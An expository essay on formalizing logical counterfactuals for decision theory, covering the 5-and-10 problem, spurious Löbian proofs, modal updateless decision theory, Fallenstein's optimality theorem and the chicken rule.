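# Competing formalizations of logical counterfactuals and what could decide between them

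## What a logical counterfactual is and why decision theory asks for one

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a statement that logic or arithmetic makes false were true. One example is "if 7 were even, 8 would be odd". Another is "if this program had printed 12 for 5 + 6, the invoice would have come out a dollar too high", said of a program that adds correctly and so can only print 11. Philosophers call such claims counterlogicals and count them among the counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose antecedent (the "if" part) could not have been true. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual such as "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled", a counterlogical has no possible course of events to describe.

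Many counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents still seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example that the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). That judgement would seem just as good after someone proved that P and NP differ. Classical logic does not support it, because in classical logic every statement follows from a falsehood. Decision theorists and logicians have proposed several definitions to improve on this, but the proposals disagree about problems that fit into a few lines of code. The question reached decision theory through work on agents that can read their own source code, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and on the forum LessWrong.

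### A program that chooses between 5 and 10 dollars

A simple example consists of two programs, an agent A() and a universe U(). A() returns either 5 or 10. U() runs A() and returns the same number, which is the payoff in dollars. Neither program takes input or uses randomness. This setup goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which proposed treating the physical universe as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) turned the idea into code, in which agent() has access to its own source and that of world(), and its task is to make world() return as large a number as possible.

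Once someone has written A() down, a finite calculation settles whether "A() = 5" is true, just as one settles whether 91 is prime. Suppose that A() returns 10. Then "A() = 5" is false in the same way as "91 is prime", and there is no situation in which that program runs correctly and returns 5. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is a function of a variable that the controller can set. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that there is no such variable here, and that the code of the two programs already fixes both outputs. Yet the reason for A() to return 10 is presumably that returning 5 would have been worse, which is a claim about an A() that returns 5.

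The simplest way to read the claim is as a material conditional, "A() = 5 → U() = u", which is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. If A() returns 10, the conditional is true whether u is 5, 0 or a million. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives an example: in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Worse, such conditionals are provable, since anyone can trace A() step by step, conclude that it does not return 5, and derive anything from the assumption that it does.

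Conditional probabilities do not obviously make the comparison possible. An agent that is certain of its own action gives the alternative probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on that alternative is 0/0. People often reply that real hardware always leaves some doubt, which makes the expectation defined but not necessarily informative about the alternative. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent keeps going left because, conditional on going right, it has gone mad and bad things follow, an expectation that reflects the damage rather than anything about the right-hand path.

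### Newcomb's problem and the trouble with causal counterfactuals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causal models among the more recent analyses of ordinary counterfactuals, and causal decision theory, the academic standard, can use them directly. A causal model represents the environment as a graph of causes and effects, with the agent's action as a single node. To evaluate an action, causal decision theory cuts the links from that node to its causes, sets the node to that action, and computes the resulting payoff. This operation is called an intervention. In the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, it gives the right answer, since setting the action to 10 yields a payoff of 10 and setting it to 5 yields 5.

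It runs into difficulty when something else in the environment depends on what A() computes. Newcomb's problem is the standard case. The agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Slepnev's version, the prediction is another call to agent() inside world().

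Intervening on the agent's action does not change the earlier prediction. If the second box holds m dollars, taking it alone pays m and taking both pays m + 1,000, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. The other two payoffs in the causal comparison, 1,001,000 and 0, would require the same program to give different outputs on two runs with the same input.

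Decision theorists dispute whether that counts against the causal answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about a version with transparent boxes, holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million while most two-boxers leave with $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reject the causal answer in a related problem, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defection is better for every p. They object that p cannot be held fixed, since one program cannot cooperate while its duplicate defects. They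 concede that if a programmer could rewrite one of the two after the copying but before the game, rewriting it to defect would be correct. Causal decision theorists can accept this description and still defend defection, but they cannot claim that an intervention on one copy respects the logical tie between the copies.

An obvious repair is to replace A() with a constant everywhere U() calls it, then run U(). On Slepnev's Newcomb program this gives 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, as one-boxers would like. But the repair only works if someone has labelled the calls. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent rewritten in another programming language, the substitution misses it and we get the causal answer again. An agent that can *prove* that the copy always returns the same output as itself doesn't need the label, and this is the main reason to look for counterfactuals in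 a theory of proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives this motive explicitly in *UDT with Known Search Order*. He could have got the right values in his simple universe by evaluating all possible policies from outside, but he wants to understand agents that recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

### Peano arithmetic, Gödel and Löb

The usual theory for such proofs is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA proves arithmetical facts such as 2 + 2 = 4. It can also express claims about programs, such as "A() = 10", because numbers can code programs and their runs. If A() halts with output 10, PA proves that it does.

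Numbers can code proofs as well. The notation □P, read "box P", stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of P". So □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. PA is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, so if PA is sound, it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound. The natural way to express that belief in PA's own language is with the instances of □P → P, but PA cannot prove all of them. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* calls this a problem of self-trust.

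Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the best-known instance. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, that is, the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Pick any particular number and PA can check that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA cannot prove the general statement that no number does. (A proof would reassure nobody anyway: as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes, an inconsistent theory proves everything, its own consistency included.)

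Since PA does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), adding □(0 = 1) to its axioms produces no contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold. So some structure satisfies every axiom of PA and contains an element that "codes a proof of 0 = 1". The element is not 0, 1, or any other number one could reach by counting, because PA proves that each of those numbers codes no such proof, as *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) explains. It is an extra element beyond all the ordinary numbers, and nobody could write out the "proof" it codes. Logicians call such a structure a nonstandard model. The sentence □(0 = 1) is true in this model, although it is false in the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

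Nonstandard models matter for counterfactuals because some false antecedents are true in them. Any sentence that PA cannot refute is true in some model of PA, and one can examine what else holds in that model. This doesn't work for a sentence that PA refutes, because it is true in no model of PA. For example, if A() halts and returns 10, PA refutes the statement that it returns 5, so there is no model of PA in which A() returns 5.

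By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. For example, PA can prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" only if it also proves 2 + 2 = 5, even though the sentence amounts only to the claim that PA does not prove this falsehood. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA with ¬P added as an axiom proves ¬□P. But "PA does not prove P" is equivalent to "PA with ¬P added is consistent", so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that ¬P contradicts PA and PA proves P.

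MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that Löb's theorem, published in 1955, turns up so often in this literature because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. *New report* announced an expository note on the theorem by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire.

### The 5-and-10 problem

The following version, from Demski and Garrabrant, gives A() an actual procedure. Each program can refer to the other's code by a standard trick called quining.

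```
U():  run A() and return the number it returns

A():  search for a long time for PA proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
      if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
      otherwise return 10
```

If the search runs long enough, A() returns 5. One would expect it to return 10, because the search should find x = 5 and y = 10, which is easy to prove from the code of U(), and no proof in favour of 5. To see why it returns 5, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

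1. Suppose that P has a proof. The search reaches it, finds x = 5 and y = 0, and A() returns 5.
2. Then U() returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true. And since A() does not return 10, the second half is true too, because its antecedent is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing beyond the code of the two programs, and PA can carry it out. Hence PA proves □P → P.
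4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The search finds a proof of P, and A() takes the 5 dollars.

A proof of this kind is called a *spurious proof*. It is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, but it succeeds only because the agent does not take that action. The statement "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is provable in PA, and it is true. More thinking time does not help, because a longer search still includes the proof.

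*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions the argument's first step, which infers "A() finds it" from "P has a proof". The worry is fair, and there are two ways to address it. One is to give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so that A() finds a proof whenever one exists. The other is to use versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which apply once the limit is large enough.

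The example is also somewhat rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because a successful proof leads to 5 and the default is 10. Benson-Tilsen's agent treats the two actions more evenly. For each action it looks for a proof of some payoff, keeps the first one it finds, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose this agent provably takes 5. Then it provably does not take 10, so it is provable that taking 10 yields 0. If the agent finds that proof before the genuine one, it records a payoff of 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it takes 5. Thus "the agent provably takes 5" provably implies "the agent takes 5", and by Löb's theorem it is provable that the agent takes 5. The same argument with the roles exchanged would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA cannot prove both if it is consistent. Search order determines which argument works, because the argument for 5 requires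 the agent to know that it would find "10 yields 0" before any other statement about the payoff of 10. On this analysis, the agent goes wrong because it knows this particular fact about itself, and agents that don't may avoid the problem.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) gave the first concrete construction, and credits Fallenstein with noticing the danger. Its agent receives a proof from a helper program instead of searching for one itself, checks it, and acts on it if it validly shows some action to be best. The helper looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5, although any other action would actually yield 10. The helper finds such a proof through the same Löbian loop, the proof passes the check, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Checking validity therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Slepnev shows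 that preferring short proofs doesn't prevent it either, by adding a long computation to the branch that yields 10. This lengthens the legitimate proof but leaves the spurious one about as short as before, since the spurious proof can ignore that branch.

A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post shows why a source of counterfactuals can't be graded by how many of its statements are true. Suppose world() pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, but an adviser asserts that action 1 yields $1 and action 2 yields $5. The agent believes this and takes action 2. Both assertions are then true as material conditionals, the first because the agent did not take action 1, yet the agent gets $995 less than it could have.

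The problem arises for agents that compare actions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* contrasts them with an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. That agent relies only on an implication whose antecedent it makes true by acting, so the implication is not vacuously true. Realistic agents seldom prove that an action is optimal, but Fallenstein argues that they can't all avoid the problem by settling for a fixed goal. The example is an agent that departs from a fallback action only if it proves that another action does better. If the fallback is taking 10, this agent can prove that taking 10 yields 1 and switch to 5.

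### Three jobs for a logical counterfactual

So far this section has considered counterfactuals only as a guide to choice. People also use them to judge the choices of others and to describe how one mathematical fact depends on another. A definition that works well for one of these uses may work badly for another.

Guiding a choice requires the least of a logical counterfactual. Slepnev's original agent collects theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u" and acts on the one with the largest u. The agent makes that theorem's antecedent true by acting on it. An informal argument in the LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10* entry suggests that an action the agent does not take could still carry an inflated value: ten beats five, so I will never take five, so taking five implies any payoff I like, so I take five. But if PA proved that the agent never takes five, then with a long enough search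 the agent would take five, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound PA therefore cannot prove "I will never take five". Commenters under Slepnev's post explained that the agent would first have to prove that no rival theorem with a higher payoff exists, which requires proving PA consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem lacks this protection because it acts on any proof that ranks five above ten, without checking whether ten also has a higher provable payoff. Modal updateless decision theory, a later version in the language of provability logic, keeps the protection by trying the best outcomes first.

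None of this makes the agent's other theorems good counterfactuals. If it proves "action 1 yields 5" and "action 2 yields 1,000", it will take action 2 and receive 1,000. That doesn't show that action 1 would have yielded 5, and one commenter doubted that the question of whether it would have has any clear meaning outside the algorithm.

That gap becomes a problem when the choice being evaluated is another agent's. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that always outputs Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. They use a proof-searching procedure to find which action would have been best for it. The procedure starts from the best outcome and happens to consider Med before High. PA proves that this agent does not output Med, and therefore that its outputting Med implies a payoff of 3, so the procedure returns Med. Nothing corrects the mistake, because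 the agent outputs Low whatever anyone proves about it. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent that reasons about another in this way will "fail miserably".

Dependence between mathematical facts is the broadest of the three jobs, and it need not involve a choice. It covers the claim about P, NP and cryptography, as well as the question of which other programs would change their outputs if A() returned something else. An exact copy surely would, and so would a program that calls A() and mirrors it 80 per cent of the time. It is much harder to say what would happen to a program that never mentions A() but tends to agree with it, or to an agent that acts on a rough model of A(). Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would violate by returning something other than its actual output, and how far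 the violation would affect other statements, though they are not sure these questions are meaningful.

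## Counterfactuals as provable implications in modal updateless decision theory

On the provable-implication account, the counterfactual "if A() = a, then U() = u" is correct when the agent's theory proves that implication. The 5-and-10 problem seems to rule this account out, because its agent loses money by acting on a provable implication. Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) still uses provable implications, but its agent looks first for a proof that some action implies the best outcome, and it stops at the first proof it finds. This is enough to prevent spurious proofs from misleading the agent.

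An agent following an "updateless" decision theory chooses the output of its algorithm that would be best. To do this, it must work out what else would change along with the output, such as the move of a duplicate. Early formal models of these theories use proofs to work this out.

### Slepnev's early models

Slepnev's 2010 agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length, which the programmer had to pick arbitrarily because nothing in the universe program determines it. Without a limit, the search may find a spurious implication before the genuine one and stop there. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* replaces the limit with a halting oracle. The agent first applies the chicken rule, which stops PA from proving that the agent will avoid some action. If any action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest provable payoff, as before.

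In Newcomb's problem, this agent takes one box. PA proves from the code of U() alone that one-boxing implies 1,000,000 and two-boxing implies 1,000. It proves no other payoff for either action. If PA proved two different payoffs for the same action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action, and the chicken rule excludes such proofs as long as PA is sound. PA cannot prove this last step, because the step relies on PA's soundness.

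Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, does without programs altogether. The agent and the universe become two sentences of arithmetic, A and U. Suppose someone offers the agent chocolate. A is true if the agent says yes, and U is true if it gets the chocolate:

- U ↔ A (the agent gets chocolate exactly if it says yes)
- A ↔ □(A → U) (the agent says yes exactly if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate)

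Since U is equivalent to A, PA proves A → U, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate. Now suppose the offer rewards "no", so that U ↔ ¬A, and the definition of A is unchanged except that it refers to this new universe. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent says yes only if PA proves that it says no. If PA is consistent, A is false, U is true, and the agent gets the chocolate again.

The same method covers Newcomb's problem and less familiar cases such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver must go straight on at one intersection and exit at the next but cannot tell them apart. The driver sees a coin flip at each intersection and may act on it. Slepnev gives the agent two sentences, "continue on heads" and "continue on tails", and four outcome sentences, one for each pair of flips. The agent first looks for a policy that provably gets it home on all four pairs,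 then on three, and so on. The best policy it can find is to continue on one face and exit on the other, which works for one pair in four. That is also the best probability available to a driver who randomises in this way.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), later restated the approach in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Slepnev notes that the program version, which came first, is equivalent to the other two versions when it has a provability oracle. The practical advantage of the modal version is that a computer can work out what the agent does.

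### Why the circular definitions work

A refers to U and U refers to A, so it isn't obvious that the two definitions determine what A and U are. A circular definition can fail by having no solution, as "a ↔ ¬a" does, or by having more than one, as "a ↔ a" does.

Provability logic, usually called GL after Gödel and Löb, shows when this happens. Its formulas contain only true, false, variables, the usual connectives and □. GL proves a formula without variables exactly when PA proves the formula's arithmetical translation. GL's fixed point theorem applies to any definition "a ↔ F(a)" in which a appears in F only inside boxes. Such a definition has a solution without variables, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent.

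The second chocolate offer defines a by a ↔ □¬a, whose solution is □(0 = 1), or "PA is inconsistent". If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬a. Conversely, if PA proves ¬a, then a is true by definition. The proof of ¬a can be checked within PA, so PA also proves a and is therefore inconsistent.

For agents, the condition about boxes means that the agent may prove things about the universe but may not run it, while the universe may run the agent. If each ran the other, neither would finish. Under this restriction, every pairing of a modal agent with a decision problem has exactly one action and one outcome. For ordinary programs, Soares and Fallenstein get the self-reference from Kleene's second recursion theorem, the result behind quining.

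### The agent on the 5-and-10 problem

Modal UDT is the following procedure. An oracle answers the question in the third line.

```
A():  for each outcome u, from best to worst
        for each action a, in a fixed order
          if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", return a
      return a default action
```

Let U() return whatever A() returns, and let the outcomes be 10, 5 and 0. To make things harder for the agent, let it consider action 5 before action 10.

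1. *Outcome 10, action 5.* The agent asks whether PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". PA certainly proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5", so a proof of both would show that A() does not return 5. But if the oracle reported such a proof, A() would return 5 on the spot, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so there is no proof and the search moves on.
2. *Outcome 10, action 10.* The agent asks whether PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10". It does, from the code of U(). A() returns 10.

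The search never reaches the outcomes 5 and 0. This breaks the Löbian loop behind the spurious proof, which works only if a proof of "10 yields 0" would make the agent take 5. Here the agent would consider such a proof only after every search for a better outcome had failed.

The search also determines what the account implies about the action the agent did not take. PA can prove that line 2 will succeed if the agent reaches it, so it proves that A() returns 5 exactly if line 1 succeeds. Line 1 succeeds exactly if PA proves that A() does not return 5. This is the definition a ↔ □¬a again, so "A() = 5" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". That statement is false, but PA cannot refute it without proving its own consistency. Hence, as one would want, PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" and does not prove "if A() = 5 then U() = 0".

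The Prisoner's Dilemma between duplicates works similarly. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields the top payoff of 3. It finds no such proof, then proves that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates without needing its copy to be identified for it.

### Models of PA as impossible worlds

By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. Equivalently, then, action a leads to u when U() returns u in every model of PA in which A() returns a. *Third-person counterfactuals* describes these models as the "impossible possible worlds" used to evaluate actions. This resembles the usual philosophical treatment of counterfactuals, which looks at what happens in worlds where the antecedent is true. However, the account has no measure of which worlds are closest, so every model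 in which the agent takes the action counts equally.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the worlds where A() returns 5 are nonstandard models in which some element "codes a proof of 0 = 1". The agent's first search succeeds there, so it returns 5, and U() returns 5 too.

If no model of PA contains the action, every claim about what the action would lead to is vacuously true. This happens if the agent above considers 10 before 5. Its first search, for a proof that taking 10 yields 10, succeeds, and PA can verify that. PA then refutes "A() = 5" and proves that taking 5 would yield 10, 0 or anything else. The agent still takes 10. If its programmer adds an unattainable payoff of 20 to the top of the list, there are again models in which the agent takes 5, because PA can't prove that every search for 20 will fail. So a payoff the agent can never get can determine whether the untaken action has a meaningful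 counterfactual.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the missing models never harm the agent. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action. Then PA also proves that this action implies the best outcome on the list, so the agent's search for the best outcome succeeds for some action. The agent takes the action it finds and, since PA is sound, gets the best outcome.

That argument guarantees only the best outcome that PA can prove attainable. PA may be too weak to prove anything useful, and Soares and Fallenstein expect it to be in environments where other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. Chance is another obstacle, because an action whose result depends on chance doesn't imply a definite outcome.

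### Fallenstein's optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem says when a stronger theory removes the first of these limits. It applies to problems that are *provably extensional*. A problem is extensional if the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, so that any two agents taking the same action get the same payoff. It is provably extensional if GL proves this:

(**a** ↔ **b**) → (**P**(**a**) ↔ **P**(**b**))

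Here **a** and **b** stand for the actions of two agents, and **P** for the outcome that the problem assigns to each.

The version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent passes this test, but the version in which the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box does not. In the latter version, an agent that always takes one box gets a million dollars, while an agent that takes one box if PA is consistent and two otherwise gets nothing. Both agents in fact take one box, but PA can prove this only of the first.

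The theorem also needs a series of increasingly strong theories. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives the standard construction. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these theories are too.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional decision problem there is a number n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+n gets the best outcome that any agent gets on that problem.

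"Any agent" means any agent expressible as formulas of provability logic. The proof uses *constant* agents, which return a fixed action without reasoning.

1. By extensionality, every agent that takes action i gets the same payoff as the constant agent for i. Call it f(i). The best payoff available to anyone is then the highest f(i).
2. Let φ be the sentence that lists these payoffs: the constant agent for action 1 gets f(1), the one for action 2 gets f(2), and so on. φ is true, although PA may not prove it.
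3. PA with φ as an extra axiom proves "if A() = i, the payoff is f(i)" for every action i. If A() returns i, it does what the constant agent does, so by extensionality it gets the same payoff.
4. The search therefore succeeds no later than the highest f(i).
5. It cannot succeed on any better outcome. If it did, the agent would take the corresponding action, and since PA with φ proves only truths, the agent would receive more than any agent can.
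6. For any formula of provability logic without variables, PA+n either proves it or refutes it once n is large enough. φ is such a formula and it is true, so PA+n proves φ from some n₀ onwards. The argument then works with PA+n in place of PA with φ.

In a variant that needs less information, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival agent if the theory proves which action the rival takes on the problem and what payoff it gets.

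A small problem shows why the extra axioms are needed. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 10 if PA is inconsistent and 0 otherwise. PA is consistent, so action 1 yields 10, but PA cannot prove this. An agent that searches for proofs in PA and considers action 1 first takes action 2 and gets nothing, instead of finding no proof and falling back on its default. PA proves that if it is inconsistent, the agent's first search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. It follows in PA that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the payoff is 0. PA proves no other implication of the required kind, so the agent finds this one on the last line of its search and acts on it. An agent that searches in PA+1 immediately proves that action 1 yields 10, so n₀ is 1 here.

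No single n is enough for every problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* makes a related point in its title about PA+100, which has a hundred more consistency axioms than PA. It also defines an *escalating* modal UDT, which uses a stronger theory for each successive search. The ordinary version can fail because its later searches cannot assume that the theory used in earlier ones is consistent, which is the assumption the PA-based agent lacked in the problem above.

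### Evil problems and two standards of success

No single n is enough because every decision theory has a problem designed to defeat it. The idea comes from the LessWrong user drnickbone and carries over to provability logic. Given a decision theory T and two actions, the "evil" problem for T compares what the agent does with what T would do on this same problem. The agent gets 10 if its action differs from T's and 5 if they match.

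T always gets 5, because it always matches itself. A constant agent that returns the other action gets 10. The problem is nevertheless provably extensional, because all agents that take the same action get the same payoff, whatever their code. Tossing a private coin does not help T much, because with three or more actions, an evil problem can reward whichever action T is least likely to take.

This is compatible with the theorem because n₀ depends on the problem. Let T be modal UDT with PA, considering action 1 before action 2. On its evil problem, T finds no proof that either action yields 10, then finds a proof that action 1 yields 5, and takes action 1. Modal UDT with PA+2 can prove that T does this, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. But modal UDT with PA+2 has its own evil problem, and doing better on that one requires a still stronger theory.

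By the theorem's standard, the PA-based agent chose badly, because a different agent in its place would have got 10. That standard replaces the agent but keeps the rest of the problem fixed, including the built-in calculation of what T does. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls this a physical counterfactual.

A logical counterfactual is about what *this* agent would have got by returning 2. The problem compares the agent with T, and the agent is T, so if it had returned 2, T would have returned 2 as well. The actions would still have matched, and the payoff would still have been 5. The provable-implication account gives the same result, since PA proves that if the agent takes action 2 it gets 5, and does not prove that it avoids action 2. On this standard the agent lost nothing by its choice, because neither action would have given it more than 5.

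The first step of the theorem's proof already depends on the replacement standard, because it substitutes constant agents for the agent under test. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the group discussed both standards and chose the replacement standard (physical counterfactuals) because it seemed easier to reason about. The post adds that the logical question seems to be the one "we really care about". If so, the theorem is good evidence that modal UDT earns high payoffs on extensional problems, but it leaves open whether the implications the agent acts on are the right counterfactuals.

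The two standards also require different information. The replacement test needs a problem with a marked slot for inserting another agent. A logical counterfactual has to work from a complete universe that already contains the agent and has no marked slot.

### Judging another agent's choice

*Third-person counterfactuals* turns the account into a way of evaluating any agent in any universe. It calls a counterfactual *first-person* when an agent uses it to choose its own action and *third-person* when someone uses it to judge whether another agent should have acted differently. Its definition has two conditions. Action i leads to outcome j if

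- PA proves that if the agent takes action i, outcome j follows, and
- PA does not prove that the agent avoids action i.

The second condition filters out spurious implications, producing one of two errors instead of a wrong answer. If PA refutes the action, there are *not enough counterfactuals*, because no model of PA contains the action. If PA neither refutes the action nor links it to any one outcome, the counterfactuals are *ambiguous*, because the action has different outcomes in different models.

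Soares and Fallenstein's procedure wrongly recommended Med for the agent that always outputs Low. PA refutes both Med and High for that agent, so the new definition gives no answer about either. The post argues that this is reasonable. Written as a modal formula, an agent that ignores its surroundings is a string of constants, one "true" and the rest "false". The universe also contains "true" and "false" in various places, and nothing in the formula shows which of them are calls to the agent. The post suggests that a better definition might answer such questions about the physical world, but it would have to use more of the world's structure than a bare formula contains.

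The small problem about PA's consistency is an example of ambiguity. In some models of PA where the PA-based agent takes action 1, "PA is consistent" holds and the agent gets 10. In others, it fails and the agent gets 0. So the account doesn't determine what the agent would have got from action 1, although it does determine that action 2 yields 0. The agent took action 2 and got 0, and the ambiguity about action 1 is a reason not to expect it to choose well here.

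*Third-person counterfactuals* calls a pair of agent and universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. For such pairs, modal UDT always takes an action that is best by the account's own counterfactuals. The post calls this result rather trivial, since the agent chooses by the same implications used to judge it. The condition also excludes some cases in which the agent obviously does well. When modal UDT considers 10 before 5, PA refutes "A() = 5", so the pair is not fully informative even though the agent gets the full 10 dollars. The post therefore widens the condition to *sufficiently informative* pairs, which are either fully informative or contain some action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the latter case, the search for the best outcome succeeds, and by soundness the agent gets it.

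A discussion under the post includes a proposal to add a level to the definition, so that action i leads to j *at level n* if both conditions hold with PA+n in place of PA. This resolves the ambiguity in the consistency problem. At level 1, every remaining model satisfies "PA is consistent", so action 1 leads to 10, and the definition correctly classifies the agent's choice of action 2 as a mistake.

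Higher levels have a drawback, though. For any modal agent, PA+n eventually proves which action the agent takes, and from then on the alternatives have no models left. In the 5-and-10 problem this already happens at PA+1, which refutes "A() = 5" because that statement is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The agent, reasoning in PA, therefore has a good counterfactual about taking 5, while an observer reasoning in PA+1 has none. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the result as a kind of relativism, in which one reasoner can find an action undetermined while another finds it determined. An outside agent with more computing power, or the same agent at a later time, may find that all the original implications have become vacuous. This makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice, especially when it understands the other agent well.

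## The chicken rule and the counterfactuals it creates

Modal UDT avoids spurious proofs through the order of its search. Slepnev's earlier agent, which uses a halting oracle, relies on a separate instruction called the chicken rule. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks each action in turn to see whether its theory proves that it will not take that action. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action immediately.

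The rule's full name is "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action, so a theory that proves only truths cannot contain such a proof. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Nesov, who developed the oracle model with Slepnev, recalls finding the rule in April 2011. His wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

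### With a provability oracle

Suppose that the agent reasons in PA, has finitely many actions, and can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence.

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for one or more actions, the agent takes the first such action it checks.
2. PA has then proved a falsehood, namely that the agent does not take that action.
3. PA is sound, so this never happens. PA does not prove "A() ≠ a" for any action a.
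4. By the completeness theorem, every action therefore has a model of PA in which the agent takes it.

So no implication about an action is vacuous. If PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", then PA has at least one model in which the agent takes a, and U() returns u in that model.

Step 3 needs soundness, not just consistency. Slepnev originally wrote that an agent that took a "refuted" action would make its theory inconsistent, but corrected this after a reader objected. Commenters then worked out the case of two actions, where the agent checks action 1 before action 2. Consistency is enough to rule out a proof of "A() ≠ 1", because a theory that proved it could also prove that this proof exists and that the agent therefore returns 1. But a proof of "A() ≠ 2" need not lead to a contradiction, because the agent reaches its second check only if the first finds no proof. To prove that the first check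 finds no proof, the theory would have to prove that "A() ≠ 1" is unprovable in the theory, and hence that the theory is consistent.

For example, an agent could reason in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but it proves that it can prove everything, including "A() ≠ 1". It therefore proves that the agent returns 1 at the first check, and so does not return 2. In fact, the first check finds no proof, the second finds the proof of "A() ≠ 2", and the agent returns 2.

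### With a bounded search

A real program has no oracle. If it halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing its run, and so can refute every other action. The untaken actions therefore have no models, unlike in the oracle version. At best, the chicken rule can ensure that the refutations are too long for the agent to find before it acts.

One way to do this is to check for refutations up to a fixed length, but then the programmer has to know in advance how long the useful proofs are. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* has the agent set the length itself:

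1. Search for proofs of the form "A() = a → U() = u" until there is one for every action. Let L be the length of the longest.
2. Search for proofs of "A() ≠ a" up to length 10^L. If one turns up, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

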